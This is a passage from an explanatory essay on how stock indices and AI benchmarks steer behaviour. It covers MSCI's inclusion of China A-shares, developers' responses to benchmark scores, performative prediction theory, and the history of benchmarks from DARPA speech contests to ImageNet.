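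Index providers also have more discretion than their published rules suggest. A committee chooses the companies in the S&P 500. In 2008, after the American government rescued the insurer AIG, the company no longer had enough publicly held shares to meet the committee's rule. The committee kept it in the index anyway because it feared that removing AIG would send the market down again.

MSCI compiles the main index of emerging markets, which funds with about $1.6 trillion followed in 2017. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, it refused to add A-shares, the shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in yuan in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Caixin Global's *China Awaits MSCI Verdict on A-Share Inclusion* (2017) lists the main reasons as limited access for foreigners, controls on moving money and opaque regulation. Fortune (2016) reported that Chinese policymakers rushed to meet MSCI's concerns in the six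 months before the third refusal, hoping inclusion would bring in up to $400 billion over a decade.

In June 2017 MSCI agreed to add A-shares to the index. According to ETF Trends, it cited a trading link called Stock Connect, which had made A-shares easier for foreigners to buy, and the mainland exchanges' loosening of a rule that financial firms get the exchanges' approval before creating certain products linked to A-shares. MSCI admitted 222 large companies at 5% of their size, which gave them about 0.73% of the index. For funds with $1.6 trillion, that comes to roughly $12 billion, far short of the hoped-for $400 billion.

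MSCI planned to add China A-shares in two steps in 2018, but reserved the right to add them in one if China abolished or greatly raised the daily limit on Stock Connect trading (MSCI, 2017). In 2019 it raised the proportion included from 5% to 20%, and Investment Week's *MSCI completes 20% partial inclusion of China A-shares in major indexes* reported that MSCI would not consider going further until investors' concerns were settled.

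One person Petry and colleagues interviewed was amazed that a private company had got Chinese officials to accept things they would never otherwise have agreed to. That is one person's impression, and China had its own reasons to attract foreign money. The rush before the 2016 review is better evidence of MSCI's influence, though mainly of its influence on timing. Some observers suspected that China had instead put pressure on MSCI, winning its place in the index by offering the company more business in China. Shanghai shares rose only 0.5% on the day of the decision, and traders quoted in the World Economic Forum's *China's stocks have taken a major step toward global acceptance* (2017) said that prices already reflected it.

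### Do providers lead their clients or follow them?

The legal scholars Scott Hirst and Kobi Kastiel call index providers "reluctant regulators". Fund managers pay the providers, so providers have good reason to do what the managers want, which is generally for an index to cover as much of the market as possible. On this view, MSCI was passing its clients' demands on to China. It refused to include A-shares in 2016, when global investors objected, and accepted them once most of the institutions it consulted were in favour.

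Nasdaq's new Fast Entry rule fits this view fairly well. Nasdaq (2026) reports that asset managers and other professionals mostly supported the rule. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that it could direct index funds' money into unproven or overpriced companies. Nasdaq adopted the rule. But Nasdaq also runs the exchange, and MarketWatch notes that the prospect of a place in the index has led some companies to move their listing there. Nasdaq may have adopted the rule as much to please companies that might list there as to please the funds.

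S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided a similar question the other way in June, when it refused to relax the S&P 500's entry rules for giant companies. A newly listed company must still trade for 12 months, and must have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Anthropic will therefore enter one famous index about a month after listing but can't enter the S&P 500 before November 2027. The firm consults investors but says it is "not bound" by their replies. It didn't publish how the replies divided, so its clients may have wanted this outcome. But fund managers' wishes are unlikely to have dictated both decisions, since many of the same companies run funds on both indices.

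Petry and colleagues accept much of the opposing view, describing index providers as building consensus among asset managers, mostly British and American ones. The providers still have considerable power over anyone outside that consensus. A single fund manager who disliked China's trading rules could only stay away, whereas MSCI could combine many managers' objections into one list of conditions.

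### What AI benchmarks have in common with indices

Stock and bond indices direct investment because a mechanical rule ties money to them, and a few firms write the rules for which securities they include.

AI benchmarks mostly lack the power of stock and bond indices to force purchases. No fund has to buy shares in the developer with the best MMLU score, and no customer has to switch to its model. Attention is also only partly concentrated on a few benchmarks. Many groups write them, and most of those that Baack and colleagues counted each appeared in only one company's announcements, though a handful appeared in many. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report, whereas a company can't choose the rules that decide whether it enters the S&P 500.

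Fund managers who pick their own shares are a closer comparison to AI developers. They are free to ignore the index, but clients compare their results with it, and a manager who strays far from it and does badly has to explain why, so many stay close. The European Union's markets regulator estimated in 2016 that between 5% and 15% of share funds there might be copying an index while charging for active management. An AI developer whose customers and investors compare benchmark scores has a similar reason to work on what the popular benchmarks test, although it doesn't have to.

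## By what steps does a benchmark change what AI developers build?

A benchmark score can change what an AI developer builds only by changing somebody's decision. That person could be a researcher who wants to publish, an engineer choosing between two versions of a model, a manager buying training data, or someone outside the company, such as a customer, an investor or a journalist. There is fairly good evidence that scores influence some of these people's decisions, and almost no evidence for others.

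### Researchers and engineers

Much of the evidence on how people use benchmark scores at work comes from *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

In academic research, whether a method gets published can depend on its benchmark score. The leader of one AI team said that if an academic paper doesn't beat the benchmark, "it won't get published". A doctoral student said the goal in academia is to "just push the number higher". This selection can change a field even if no researcher changes her plans. Suppose ten groups try ten methods, and only the three that do best on the benchmark are published. Later researchers build on those three and don't hear about the other seven, including any that would have worked better outside the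 test. Freiesleben and Zezulka report a related argument, that a benchmark which dominates its field favours methods that already suit its peculiarities.

Researchers elsewhere in machine learning describe the same pressure. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), which concerns models of atoms and molecules, warns that once a benchmark matters for funding, publication or careers, researchers favour designs that score well, sometimes at the expense of unfamiliar problems that matter more in practice. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) objects that the field treats marginal leaderboard gains as the main measure of a contribution. All of this is testimony from insiders, some of whom want the practice to change. A comparison of papers of similar quality with results just above and just below the state of the art would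 be more convincing. Baack and colleagues found that company announcements now largely define the state of the art, so academic publication probably also matters less to the largest developers.

Engineers filter in a similar way, but faster. A team changes something, such as the mix of training data, and runs the altered model on a set of tests. It keeps the change if scores rise and usually drops it if they fall. A scientist working on products told Hardy and colleagues that when a score gets worse, people look for the mistake or undo a change that was too aggressive. Some of the scientist's coworkers had worked late to swap in another saved version of a model before a release. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

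A software developer in the same study had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. In his experience, people made "minor code changes" in response to scores. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a few hundred minor changes, each kept or dropped based on a benchmark score, can alter a model more than one launch decision does.

This channel comes closest to meeting MacKenzie's criterion for effective performativity, because an engineer who reverses a change when a score falls builds a different model than she would have without the test. But the test may be the company's own. The scientist quoted above, who works on safety features, told the interviewers that public benchmarks didn't fit his company's policies. A public benchmark affects this daily work only if the team includes it among its tests or writes internal tests that resemble it.

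### Buying practice for the test

Developers also buy training material, and more and more of it looks like a benchmark. It is often a reinforcement-learning environment, which is a practice setting for a model. One might contain a copy of an online shop's back office, a task such as refunding an order and telling the customer, and a program that checks whether the refund went through. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions that passed the check more likely. A benchmark for AI agents has the same parts, and the main difference is whether anyone trains on the results. SWE-bench, for example, combines real software, a reported bug and automatic tests of the repair.

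Some vendors sell the same environments for both benchmarking and training. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* advertises environments for "rigorous benchmarking and targeted post-training". Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company raised the money to build environments for training and testing agents. Two days later, Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor, a larger data company, had bought Deeptune, a specialist in these environments.

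AI developers spend large sums on training data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the biggest deals for proprietary data at hundreds of millions of dollars. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though that figure covers much more than environments. Huang and Wang (2026) report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu that one record of a user's behaviour in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a whole work task for about 10,000 yuan.

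It is harder to show that benchmarks cause these purchases. A developer that wants to sell an office assistant would buy office environments even if nobody had published a test of office work. Huang and Wang relay claims that some in the industry buy questions to climb leaderboards, but they don't name their sources. They also describe buyers becoming stricter about returns. A developer may now compare a model trained with a vendor's data to one trained without it. If it uses a public benchmark for the comparison, the next order goes to whichever vendor's data raised the score, which gives the vendor a reason to make its next product more like the test.

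Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a benchmark score is expensive, but that people have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. A manager with a large budget and a deadline will therefore tend to spend the money on raising scores.

### Buyers, investors and the press

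Hardy and colleagues found that when people chose models for products, a poor benchmark score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. Many of their interviewees ran their own tests or had people try the model before deciding. One developer who had read through MMLU's questions called them "awful". A chief technology officer knew of no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company checked results by hand.

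If most customers behave like this, a developer gains more from avoiding a bad score on any well-known test than from coming first on one of them. That would push developers towards similar models that are passable on every popular test, and give them less reason to specialise. The interviews can't confirm this, because they predate most of today's AI agents and nearly all the interviewees build or study AI systems rather than buy them. Sales records would be better evidence, ideally showing how orders for a model changed after its rank changed but its quality didn't.

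Investors could matter more than customers, because developers need their money to train large models. An investor who can't judge a model directly might reasonably look at its benchmark scores, but there is little evidence on how often that happens. During one funding boom, the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo kept hearing investors justify their bets by a founder's background instead, such as having been a lead author on the paper for Meta's Llama model or a star doctoral student at Stanford. This is only an anecdote, and such founders may owe part of their reputation to benchmark results. Economists have started to study the subject, for example in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026).

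The evidence that press coverage influences what developers build is the weakest of all. Companies clearly write announcements for journalists to repeat, as Google did when it set Gemini Ultra's MMLU score beside OpenAI's, but we can only guess whether the coverage then changes what a rival trains. Outside AI, however, a well-studied magazine ranking did change the institutions it ranked.

### What a ranking did to law schools

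*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. In the period researchers have studied most closely, its formula combined a school's reputation among academics and lawyers, its students' test scores and grades, its spending, and its graduates' success in finding jobs. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and admissions staff about the rankings for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). "Reactivity" is their word for people changing their behaviour because somebody is measuring it.

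Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and away from those who needed it most. They sent glossy brochures to the people who fill in the reputation survey. Some placed applicants with weaker scores in part-time programmes, which the formula ignored at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. The last two tactics are gaming, but the scholarships do bring in students with better test scores, and they leave less money for everybody else.

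The ranking was also partly self-fulfilling. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 show that a school's rank affected where applicants chose to go and whom the school admitted. A school that moved up by chance could attract stronger applicants, whose test scores then helped keep it there. This is close to Barnesian performativity, since small and sometimes random differences between schools became real ones. Something similar could happen in AI if a high score helps a developer gain the staff, customers and money to train a better next model.

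Law schools, however, had less freedom than AI developers do, because one ranking dominated their field and gave every school a single number. Business schools appear in several rankings that disagree, and Sauder and Espeland have argued that this leaves their deans more room to resist any one of them. AI benchmarks are more like the business-school rankings in this respect. The law schools are therefore good evidence that a score can reorganise honest institutions, but a typical AI benchmark probably has a smaller effect.

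### Why a lopsided test costs users something

The scholarship example can be turned into arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between two abilities, say mathematics and drafting contracts. Each ability equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units help most. Users value the two equally, but the benchmark gives mathematics a weight of 0.8 and contracts 0.2:

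score = 0.8 × √a + 0.2 × √b

user value = 0.5 × √a + 0.5 × √b

Here a is the effort on mathematics, b is the effort on contracts, and a + b = 100. An even split makes each ability 7.07, so the score and the user value are both 7.07.

To maximise the score, the developer shifts effort until one more unit would raise the score equally whether spent on mathematics or contracts. That happens when √a is four times √b, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. Effort on mathematics is then 16 times effort on contracts, or about 94 units compared with 6.

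| What the developer maximises | Effort on mathematics | Effort on contracts | Score | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User value | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Score and user value, counted equally | 78 | 22 | 7.99 | 6.77 |
| Score | 94 | 6 | 8.25 | 6.06 |

In this example, the model's mathematics improved from 7.07 to 9.70 without anyone cheating, but its contract drafting fell from 7.07 to 2.43. Its benchmark score rose by 17%, while its usefulness to users fell by 14%.

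The loss depends heavily on how lopsided the test is and how much the developer cares about it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a developer that maximises the score still spends 69 units on mathematics, but users lose only 2%. In the middle row of the table, the developer cares as much about its users as about the benchmark, and the loss is 4%. If buyers do their own testing, as many of those Hardy and colleagues interviewed did, something like the middle row is more plausible than the bottom one.

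The example also holds total effort fixed, which favours the critics of benchmarks, because a public contest may persuade a developer to work harder. If the developer raised its total effort from 100 units to 136 and still maximised the score, user value would return to 7.07. Users who needed contracts would be much worse off than under the even split, but users who needed mathematics would gain as much as the others lost.

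Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out a general version. They adapt a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which an employer designs a pay scheme for a worker with several tasks. Here the benchmark designer takes the employer's place and the developer takes the worker's. In the simplest case, with one test item, the best weight is

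v = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how much improvement effort can buy, s is how much the result varies by luck, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If luck didn't matter, s would be zero and the item should simply get its social value as its weight. If r × s is as large as x, it should get half of that, because a developer will hesitate to invest in something that may not show up in its score. With many items, the formula also takes account of training that improves several abilities at once. Such spillovers can make a lopsided benchmark less harmful than it is in the two-ability example, where everything spent on mathematics is lost to contracts.

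Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard collection of questions that includes MMLU. They estimated social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Few of the questions drew mainly on activities that workers wanted improved, and the mathematics sets did poorly on this measure. The cheapest way to improve was further training on example answers for half the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and more general pretraining for only 14%. Developers trying to raise a plain average over all the questions would therefore favour the first method. The audit used small models, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, scientists and safety. The theory also describes what would follow if developers chase the score, and provides no evidence that they do.

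### The theory of performative prediction

In the effort example, the developer responds once and the benchmark never changes. A branch of machine learning studies what happens when the response leads to a new measure, which leads to a new response. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began this work by studying models that change people's behaviour by predicting it. For instance, a bank may predict that a borrower is likely to default and charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

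Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once people use that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the average error on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

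This gives two ideas of a good model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model has the lowest error on the data it has produced, so retraining it on those data does not change it.

Their example is a biased coin, but the same thing can happen with borrowers. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would default if the bank treated everybody alike. Each percentage point by which the bank's forecast for a group exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that group's default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. The bank forecasts 70% for the first group, raises its interest rate, and sees 74% default. It retrains, forecasts 74%, and sees 74.8%. The next round gives 74.96%, and the rate eventually settles at 75%. The forecast is then exactly right, partly because the higher interest rate caused more defaults. The second group settles at 25%.

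The optimal forecast for the first group is about 83%, even though only 77% of the group would then default. The bank's forecast is wrong by nearly seven points, but its average squared error is slightly lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188), because the forecast pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's accuracy, not to what is good for the borrowers.

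Retraining doesn't always settle down. Imagine an event that happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and fails to happen otherwise, like a traffic jam that drivers avoid once an app predicts it. The forecaster will switch between 0 and 1 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes slightly. The error function's least curvature around its minimum is γ, and β is the fastest its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. The bank's gap shrinks to a fifth each round, from 5 points to 1 and then 0.2. When people react weakly to the model, the stable and optimal points are also close together. If any of the conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never converges.

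Real reactions may be strong, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still work if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Let q be a video's quality, which the site can't affect, and let f be the current prediction. In one simple version, the next prediction is

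(q + 2f) / (1 + d)

where d is a penalty that the site sets on large predictions. With no penalty, a video of quality 1 that starts with a prediction of 1 goes to 3, 7 and 15, and keeps growing. With d = 3, it goes to 0.75 and then 0.625, and approaches 0.5. A video of quality 2 approaches 1. The predictions are too low, but they end up in proportion to quality, so the site ranks the videos correctly.

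### Fitting the theory to benchmarks

These theories are mostly about people who react to predictions, whereas a benchmark affects AI models. To apply the theories to benchmarks, θ has to stand for the test's questions and weights, and D(θ) for the population of AI models that developers build once they know the test. Retraining then means revising the benchmark. Someone also has to choose an outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as usefulness to customers. Banks find out which borrowers defaulted, but benchmark designers rarely collect comparable data on outcomes, and without it they cannot calculate an error to minimise.

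Once there is such an outcome, the theory distinguishes two changes that look the same on a leaderboard. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates a shift in the kinds of cases that appear from a shift in how their features relate to the outcome. If developers respond to a test by making models that are better all round, high scores become more common but mean what they did before. In the effort example, their meaning changes. A customer who had learned from earlier models that a score of 7.07 goes with a user value of 7.07 would see a score of 8.25, expect a user value of about 8.25, and get 6.06.

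Benchmarks also need a different objective from performative risk. A designer who wanted only accurate scores might accept a test that made every model alike, since identical models are easy to predict. Users want good models, so the objective in Haupt and colleagues' model, which counts the value of what developers build, suits benchmarks better.

Some of the theory's assumptions also fit benchmarks badly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but developers would have much stronger models next year even if the test stayed the same. The theory also assumes that small changes have small effects, but a small change in a test can have a large effect when only a handful of companies train the largest models and one of them can redirect its whole budget. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points to neighbouring theories that start from what each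 party wants and what it would give up under each option, which is probably more realistic with so few developers.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a forecaster can generalise from a sample when its predictions affect the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the predictions hold in the sample but fail in the population. In the paper's example of German jobseekers, the more people an employment office sends on training courses because of its forecasts, the weaker the guarantee that those forecasts will hold for everyone else. By analogy, the more strongly a benchmark steers developers, the less its scores may reveal about abilities outside the test.

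A designer with good intentions and full information can still revise a test badly. In the effort example, suppose she notices that models have become four times as good at mathematics as at contracts, and swaps the weights to correct it. The developer swaps its effort too, and the next models are four times as good at contracts. Each further swap reverses the imbalance again, and user value stays at 6.06. If she had moved each weight only halfway, both would have become 0.5, the developer would have split its effort evenly, and the models would have become equally good at both tasks.

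## How far have benchmarks redirected AI research, and would it have gone there anyway?

Benchmarks helped change the methods AI researchers use at least once, in speech recognition in the late 1980s, and probably again in image recognition after 2012. It is much harder to tell whether they changed the problems researchers work on, because the features that make a problem easy to test tend to make it attractive for other reasons too.

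### A funder that wanted proof

Before benchmarks, American AI researchers had little reason to measure their results. From the 1950s to the 1980s, DARPA gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews, archives and publication counts, reports that some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for, and that grant holders kept a "code of silence" so as not to embarrass one another. The managers had to judge the work by a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

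In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one last attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

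When DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, its managers Allen Sears and Charles Wayne needed a project that could survive this kind of attack. They settled on the Common Task Framework, under which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. The linguist Mark Liberman recalls a colleague complaining that it was "like being in first grade again". Kenneth Church, a language researcher quoted in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, calls the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

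Two systems entered the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's system followed rules that people had written. BBN, a technology company, entered a system that used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN's system won narrowly, to everybody's surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

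Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contest gave doubters a result that was hard to dispute and attached money to it. This is good evidence of effective performativity, though not conclusive, because computers had only recently become fast enough, and recordings plentiful enough, to train such models well. Statistical methods would probably have won eventually, and the contest may mainly have affected how soon they did.

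Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different account, in which the 1987 result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. Koch and Peterson date the funding collapse before the contest, and *Datasets* describes Wayne's programme as a way around that collapse. Their chronology, in which the benchmark brought money back, is more convincing because DARPA was already paying for the shared speech data in 1986.

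Speech researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) compares their early experience with the historian Theodore Porter's finding that experts tend to adopt numerical standards when outsiders distrust them, as the US Army Corps of Engineers did when it took up cost–benefit analysis under political pressure. But the speech researchers came to enjoy being measured. Liberman likens the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and calls it "addictive".

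Campolo offers two hypotheses about what this did to research. The first is that benchmarks settle disputes. Two camps that disagree about what it means to understand speech can still agree on which system made fewer mistakes, so they can stop arguing about theory and go back to work. The second is that benchmarks focus researchers on beating the current best score. When a benchmark is saturated, somebody releases a harder one and researchers start again on that, so a field can continue this way for a long time without anyone asking where it is heading.

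### Prizes, photographs and product launches

Government money was no longer essential by 2006, when the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) treats the Netflix Prize as the point when benchmarking became a public competition. Netflix released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and showed every team's progress on a leaderboard. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms.

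Netflix never used the winning system because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running something so complicated. The company had also started streaming films in 2007, so it could see what people watched and when they stopped, and no longer had to rely on star ratings.

Academics, however, kept working on ratings. *Datasets* credits the contest with years of research on filling in missing ratings, sometimes called "the Netflix problem". This suggests that the contest itself drew researchers, since Netflix's commercial interest had moved elsewhere. But other companies still wanted to predict ratings, and Netflix had published more data than academics could usually get. Some researchers may have taken up the problem because of the data and would have done so without the prize.

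ImageNet raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989. The main differences were its size (60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000) and the graphics chips that made it possible to train. As in 1987, an old and unpopular method won once computers were powerful enough for it.

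The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, because of the stigma attached to it. This is a participant's guess, though it fits what happened in speech recognition. But ImageNet was also a training set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, far larger than anything academics had had before, and AlexNet needed them, so ImageNet's influence as a test is hard to separate from its influence as a source of training data. Tests for language models mostly come without matching training material, so ImageNet may be a poor guide to how strongly those tests steer research.

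The ImageNet contest's choice of categories was partly arbitrary. Of the 1,000 categories, 118 were breeds of dog and only three described people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Researchers at the time wanted categories that were hard to tell apart, as dog breeds are. The choice probably did little harm, because engineers later used models trained on ImageNet as a starting point for many other image tasks.

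Language models changed the incentive again. A speech team in 1988 built a system for one task and hoped for a grant, whereas the developer of a language model trains it on general text, runs it on dozens of tests and uses the results to sell it. In its paper introducing Gemini, Google reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score on 30, according to Orr and Kang.

### How narrow did research become?

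Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers rely on the same few datasets. Their source was Papers With Code, a website that matched machine-learning papers with the datasets they used. For the main analysis they counted 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets, spread over 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality:

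G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected figure is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose researchers used a task's five datasets 68, 8, 8, 8 and 8 times. The differences add up to 480 and the denominator is 1,000, so the result is 0.48 before correction and 0.48 × 5/4 = 0.60 after it.

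The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a smaller rise in language research. They also checked where the datasets came from. The table gives the figures for the median task in each area.

| Area | Share of papers using data borrowed from another task | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
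|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Outside language research, people made many datasets for their own problems but mostly used well-known ones made for other problems. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their models on data made for image generation. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses in the collection.

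The adjustments rule out the growth or aging of tasks as the only reason concentration rose, but several harmless explanations remain. Researchers need some common data to compare results, and large datasets are expensive to make. The coefficient also rises when people publish new datasets that hardly anyone uses. If five more datasets appeared in the example above, with one use each, the coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.76 even though almost everyone was working as before.

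More importantly, these figures measure concentration in the tests, not in the research. If a hundred teams tried a hundred different ideas on ImageNet, the coefficient would still be close to 1. Comparisons within a task also don't show whether benchmarks drew people to that task. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the institutions behind popular datasets shape the field's agenda.

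Koch and Peterson come closer to measuring research itself by estimating how many papers appeared on each machine-learning method from 1993 to 2018. For most of that time, several methods took turns being popular. In 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply while the numbers for the other methods stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety.

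They partly blame benchmarks. If a paper has to beat the state of the art, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best model. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power may bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

The timing shows that benchmarks alone can't explain the shift to neural networks. Speech and language researchers had used benchmarks since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several methods flourished side by side. Around 2012, graphics chips and huge datasets began to favour neural networks over other methods, and technology companies began hiring the people who built them. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

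Koch and Peterson accept all of this and see benchmarks as one of several conditions that let deep learning become dominant. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes an "intricate symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large neural networks are unusually good at, and the networks are so hard to interpret that a benchmark is often the only practical way to judge them. That is plausible, but counts of papers can't show how strong either effect was. Researchers may also have converged on deep learning simply because it worked.

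### Ideas that score badly at first

If a method wins because it is better, the field loses little by dropping the others. But Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry about losing ideas that would have become better later. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and came to serve another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. A trait has to survive long enough to gain its second use, and they argue that ideas do too. In their view, benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by withholding support from work that doesn't score well yet.

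One of their examples is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and it gathered citations slowly while the field preferred the rival support vector machines. LSTMs later powered voice assistants. Neural networks for translation also appeared in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Established methods had years of tuning and software behind them, and a new method had to match that before it could look competitive.

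The obvious objection is that all these ideas survived, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ones that didn't. They compare this to conservation, where most people accept that variety is worth protecting even though biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers that found topic diversity had stopped growing, and theoretical models in which loosely connected groups of scientists agree more slowly but are more often right. This is a reasonable case for keeping research varied, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Lotfi and colleagues name industry, computing costs and the success of particular methods as other causes.

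Some of the history that Lotfi and colleagues give also fits their argument less well than they suggest. They write that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and that the field moved accordingly. But on the MNIST leaderboard from February 1999, which *Datasets* reproduces, the best entry is a neural network with an error of 0.7%, and the best support vector machine has 0.8%. Support vector machines and related methods did take the lead for a while in the early 2000s, so scores may have mattered then. Koch and Peterson write that the field also shifted because neural networks were difficult to train and support vector machines came with attractive mathematical guarantees. This preference for theory probably caused some of the damage that Lotfi and colleagues attribute to benchmarks.

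Another of their examples is attention, the central technique in today's language models, which they credit to a varied research community that included linguists. It came out of machine translation, for which DARPA had promoted benchmarks. They also mention the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images. A reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Reviewers evidently accepted at least some work without a winning benchmark score.

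### The case for benchmarks

Without shared tests, it can be impossible to know whether a method works. In the early 1960s, Bell Labs researchers Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Two other researchers had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Orr and Kang report that it recognised 19.6% on the shared set. Highleyman offered to post copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, but warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

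Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and author of a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them for years. Statisticians advise locking test data away, because anyone who uses the same test repeatedly will keep changes that happen to suit those particular questions. Hardt writes that benchmarks worked even though, by this reasoning, the scores should have become meaningless.

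The best evidence that benchmarks worked comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, as Koyejo summarises in *Compass and certificate*. For example, two models that had scored 80% and 75% might have scored 68% and 62% on the new test. The original scores would have overstated how accurate the models were on new images, but still correctly identified the better one.

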